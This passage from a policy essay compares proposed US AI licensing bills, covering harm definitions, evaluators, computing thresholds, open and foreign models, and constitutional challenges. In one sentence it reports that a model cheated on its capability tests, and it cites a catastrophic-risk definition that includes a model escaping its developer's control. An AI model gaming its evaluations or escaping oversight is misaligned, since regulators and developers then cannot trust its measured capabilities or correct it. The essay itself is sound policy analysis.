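Under FRONTIER, a developer could release its model unless the government stepped in. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the July version, in which the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the Secretary would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. Weak evidence alone could stop a release under MONITOR but not under FRONTIER.

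SAFE AI falls between the two. The government would set safety standards, its own evaluators would test models inside the companies, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

In the table, an asterisk marks details from the July version of FRONTIER, which the November revision may have changed. "Not described" means Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the bills doesn't cover the point.

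| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which harms must someone study? | Not described | Those covered by the government's safety standards | Catastrophic risks only* |
| Who does the study? | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Developers, with independent organizations checking the largest* |
| Who can block release? | The new regulator, by withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order* |
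| Does it cover internal use? | Not described | Yes, with tests before internal deployment | Yes, through reports and emergency orders* |
| Are results published? | Not described | Not described | Yes, with redactions* |
| When do duties begin? | Not described | Emergency orders almost immediately, most other measures after 18 months | The regulator has 180 days to write the main rules* |

### Which harms the bills leave out

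The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve an AI model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack, theft or similar act without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

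Like the similar definition in California's law, this leaves out hiring discrimination, job loss, emotional dependence and gradual changes in voters' opinions.

The definition could still improve research on whether models help people with weapons. It counts a model's help only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available," so a developer has a reason to compare people who use the model with people who have only the internet, as Hong and colleagues did in their biology trial.

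SAFE AI could cover more, depending on what standards the regulator wrote. But in the sponsors' November statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs names threats to public safety, critical infrastructure and national security, and nobody quoted mentions discrimination, jobs or persuasion. Maloy makes the basic argument for a license, that developers should be able to show "they've done their homework" before wide use, but this seems to mean studying the risk of disasters. Hashim and colleagues don't mention a duty to study everyday societal harms in any of the three bills.

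### What evaluators, liability and growth limits could add

SAFE AI's evaluators would work inside the companies, which could make bad results harder to hide. Boeing's regulators never heard about the simulator test in which a pilot took too long to respond. An evaluator inside Boeing might have heard about it, and one inside an AI company might notice the developer repeating a test in private until the model passed. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called a similar idea, "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies, one of the most promising suggestions.

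FRONTIER would reserve the closest outside scrutiny for a few companies. Under the July version, only a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a verification organization. The verifier would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it, which would give developers a reason to study benefits as well as dangers. Developers would choose and pay the verifier, but the July version would have federal auditors report each year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry.

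SAFE AI would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would help in an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, where the victim knows what happened and who did it. It would help less when people can't trace their losses to a model.

The draft's most unusual provision would let the Commerce Department's testing center require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or how much computing power and other resources go into developing them. The center could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

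A company would have to measure capabilities reliably to obey a limit on them, so the limit could lead to research into how quickly AI is speeding up its own development. Capabilities are difficult to measure, as METR found when GPT-5.6 cheated on its tests. A limit on computing power would be easier to check, but a company could still make faster progress by finding better training methods.

All of this depends on having enough evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a different proposal, from OpenAI, that would require the government to test each model before release but let developers go ahead if the government missed a deadline. The institute points out that this rule would bind developers only if the testing center had enough staff and tools to keep up. If MONITOR had no deadline, it would have the opposite problem,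 because an overworked regulator would delay releases.

In a September letter published by ARI (2026), advocacy groups asked Senate leaders for, at minimum, binding safety standards set by the government rather than companies. SAFE AI meets that demand, but FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards. The July version of FRONTIER did improve on current practice by making emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. Each order had to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. If such a law had applied in June, Anthropic would have known what it needed to fix in Fable 5, though officials might have tried to justify the ban on other grounds.

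### Can a government find the developers?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think licensing can't be enforced. In AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, written when GPT-4 was among the best models, they point out that malicious developers can train models without a license. A government could make data centers report customers who use a lot of computing power. But as chips and training methods improve, a model with the same abilities needes less computing power, so the government would have to watch more and more people. They think this monitoring would take draconian surveillance and unprecedented international cooperation, and would delay the problem by a few years at most.

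The cost of training an image-recognition program to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. By one estimate, Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, cost less than $1 million to train on 384 chips over two months.

In *Certified Safe*, Cole Salvador proposes licensing only the largest projects, starting with approval before large-scale training. These projects are much easier to find than small ones. Falcon's chips could have performed at most about 6 × 10^23 operations in 60 days, or 0.6% of the 10^26 that would bring a model under California's law or the July version of FRONTIER. To reach that threshold in the same time, a developer would have needed about 62,000 of those chips running at full speed. Newer chips are faster, but a project of that size still needs a big data center, a lot of electricity and a supplier who knows where the chips went, and few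 companies can afford it.

Both sides can be right, because Salvador is talking about the most advanced models of the day, while Kapoor and Narayanan are talking about a fixed level of ability. Suppose a training run at the threshold costs $70 million today. The cost of matching that model would fall to $1 million in about eight years if it fell as it did for image recognition, or in about four if it fell by two-thirds each year. A regulator could watch the leading companies throughout that period but would gradually lose track of who could build a model as capable as today's.

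A license meant to produce research can work even if some developers avoid it, but a single developer who ignores the law can defeat a license meant to keep a dangerous ability away from everyone. A few years is long enough for the leading companies to run trials on emotional dependence or on help with weapons, and others can use the findings when cheaper models catch up.

Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that a license could cause societal harm by leaving a few companies in control. If most employers screened applicants with the same licensed model, someone rejected by one might be rejected by all of them. A test like Gao and colleagues' wouldn't reveal this, because it checks whether one model treats groups differently, not whether different employers reject the same people. A regulator would have to ask for research on how employers' decisions overlap, and no single developer has the data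 for that.

### Why a computing threshold can miss capable models

Lawmakers like computing thresholds because a developer knows before training starts roughly how much computing power it will use. But that amount is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

Better methods are one way a capable model could fall below the threshold. If the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations now will take about 4 × 10^24 in three years, far below the threshold. A developer can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, which passes on much of the larger model's skill at a fraction of the cost. Developers can improve a finished model without retraining it by running it longer on each answer, giving it software tools or having many copies work together.

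A specialized model can be dangerous without being large. One trained only on biological data might help design a pathogen. A companion chatbot with 50 million lonely users could do a lot of damage even if it was trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

A regulator that could lower the threshold might keep up with better methods. Trahan's office says the July version let the regulator raise FRONTIER's thresholds, but doesn't mention a power to lower them. Raising them would exempt companies whose models had become ordinary, but it wouldn't help the regulator find small models that had become dangerous.

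A regulator could instead use the computing threshold to decide which developers to monitor before training, then use user counts and cheap capability tests to find models the threshold missed.

### Open models, foreign developers and internal use

Anyone can alter an open model, including by removing its safeguards. FRONTIER's July version counts both the original training and any substantial modification toward the threshold, so a large model would stay above it after a small change. A person with little money who altered a large model might have to publish a report on it, but wouldn't be subject to FRONTIER's audits and verifiers, which apply only to companies that spend heavily on AI. Someone who hides their name could ignore even the reporting requirement.

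The best time to research an open model's harms is before its original release. A regulator could ask the developer to test how easily someone can remove the safeguards, and to assume in its other tests that someone already has.

The requirements would be harder to enforce against foreign developers. The July version covers any developer that operates in interstate or foreign commerce, so it would apply to a Chinese company that sold its model to Americans. The US government could bar American cloud companies from hosting an unlicensed model and American businesses from using it. It couldn't easily stop people from downloading a copy from a foreign website, and it couldn't make a company with no American business run an eight-week trial. Developers that want American customers would still have the incentive, but evasion by others would put them at a disadvantage, and they would cite that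 to argue for easier tests.

Models that a company uses only internally raise a different problem, because the regulator knows who the developer is but may not know the models exist. SAFE AI deals with this most directly by requiring tests before internal deployment. FRONTIER's July version requires large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use and lets the Secretary suspend that use.

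Employees are often outsiders' only source of information about such models. According to ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the July version of the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. This omission is serious because the bill relies on companies to report their own internal risks.

Known developers could also break the rules and pay the fine. The July version set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for most offenses. If delay cost a large developer even half the €8 million a day in the earlier example, it might lose less by releasing a model before the safety report was ready. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day and could be a crime, so a developer would have much more reason to obey one.

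### Free speech

A developer that lost its license, or never got one, would probably argue that the law violated the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that require government permission to publish. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel struck down a rule that required a license to export encryption code, because the panel considered the code speech. The ruling isn't binding precedent, since the court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government then relaxed the rule. But the case closely resembles the situation of a developer that wants to publish an open model.

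The government would reply that it is regulating what the software does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but still upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted the program's function. That reasoning applies even more clearly to a model that breaks into computer networks. Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat them that way at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death.

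A First Amendment ruling could change how much research developers do to get a license. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state that reviewed films before release could ban one only if its censor promptly went to court and proved that the film was unprotected. If judges applied that rule to AI models, the regulator would have to prove that a model was dangerous, so a developer could again benefit from not looking for harms.

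This risk is greatest for research on persuasion. A regulator that refused to license a chatbot because it changed too many voters' minds would be judging speech by its political effect. Courts could strike down even a duty to report. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A rule would be easier to defend in court if it required measurements, such as how far a chatbot shifts opinions in an experiment, without asking the developer to say which opinions are harmful.

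### Administrative law

Developers could also argue that officials had gone beyond the powers Congress gave them. The Supreme Court ruled in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political importance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. If a statute mentioned only "safety," a regulator that demanded research on jobs or loneliness could easily lose in court.

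The best defense is a specific statute. Congress can clearly create a license, as it did for drugs and nuclear reactors, and can list the harms that developers must study. It can also leave officials a lot of discretion. In *NBC v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a system that awarded radio licenses according to the "public interest." That standard is vaguer than whether a model is unacceptably dangerous.

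MONITOR and FRONTIER carry an additional risk because they rely on private verifiers. Courts let private organizations advise an agency, but the agency must make the final decision. A regulator that approved whatever the verifiers passed could lose in court and would also be easy for developers to influence.

An agency must also explain its decisions well enough for a judge to see that they aren't arbitrary. These explanations would help developers plan their research, but they take time to produce. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of an incident serious enough to report. If an AI regulator took that long to define its terms, developers would have replaced their models many times before the first study was due.

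### Equal protection

The Constitution also limits how the government can treat companies differently. Courts usually accept any reasonable basis for distinguishing between businesses, so a rule based on the size of a model or its developer would probably survive a challenge. A company that officials singled out would have a better case. The Supreme Court held in *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000) that even one property owner can sue if the government intentionally, and without a rational reason, treats that owner differently from others in the same position. A developer could make that argument if the government blocked its model but approved a rival's more dangerous one. The government would answer that no two models are alike and that judging them takes expert discretion.

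Race is a harder issue. Developers could argue that a standard like Tutt's, which limits how far a hiring program may underrepresent protected groups, pushes them to adjust scores by race to get a license. The Supreme Court's decision against race-conscious college admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) would strengthen their case. Supporters would reply that measuring a difference doesn't require anyone to erase it, and that a developer could remove a flawed question instead of changing anyone's score.

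A regulator could avoid much of this dispute by requiring tests with paired applications like those Gao and colleagues used, because a model passes by treating the two applicants the same. But the test would miss a program that rejects people for living in certain neighborhoods, a kind of indirect discrimination that Tutt's standard would catch.
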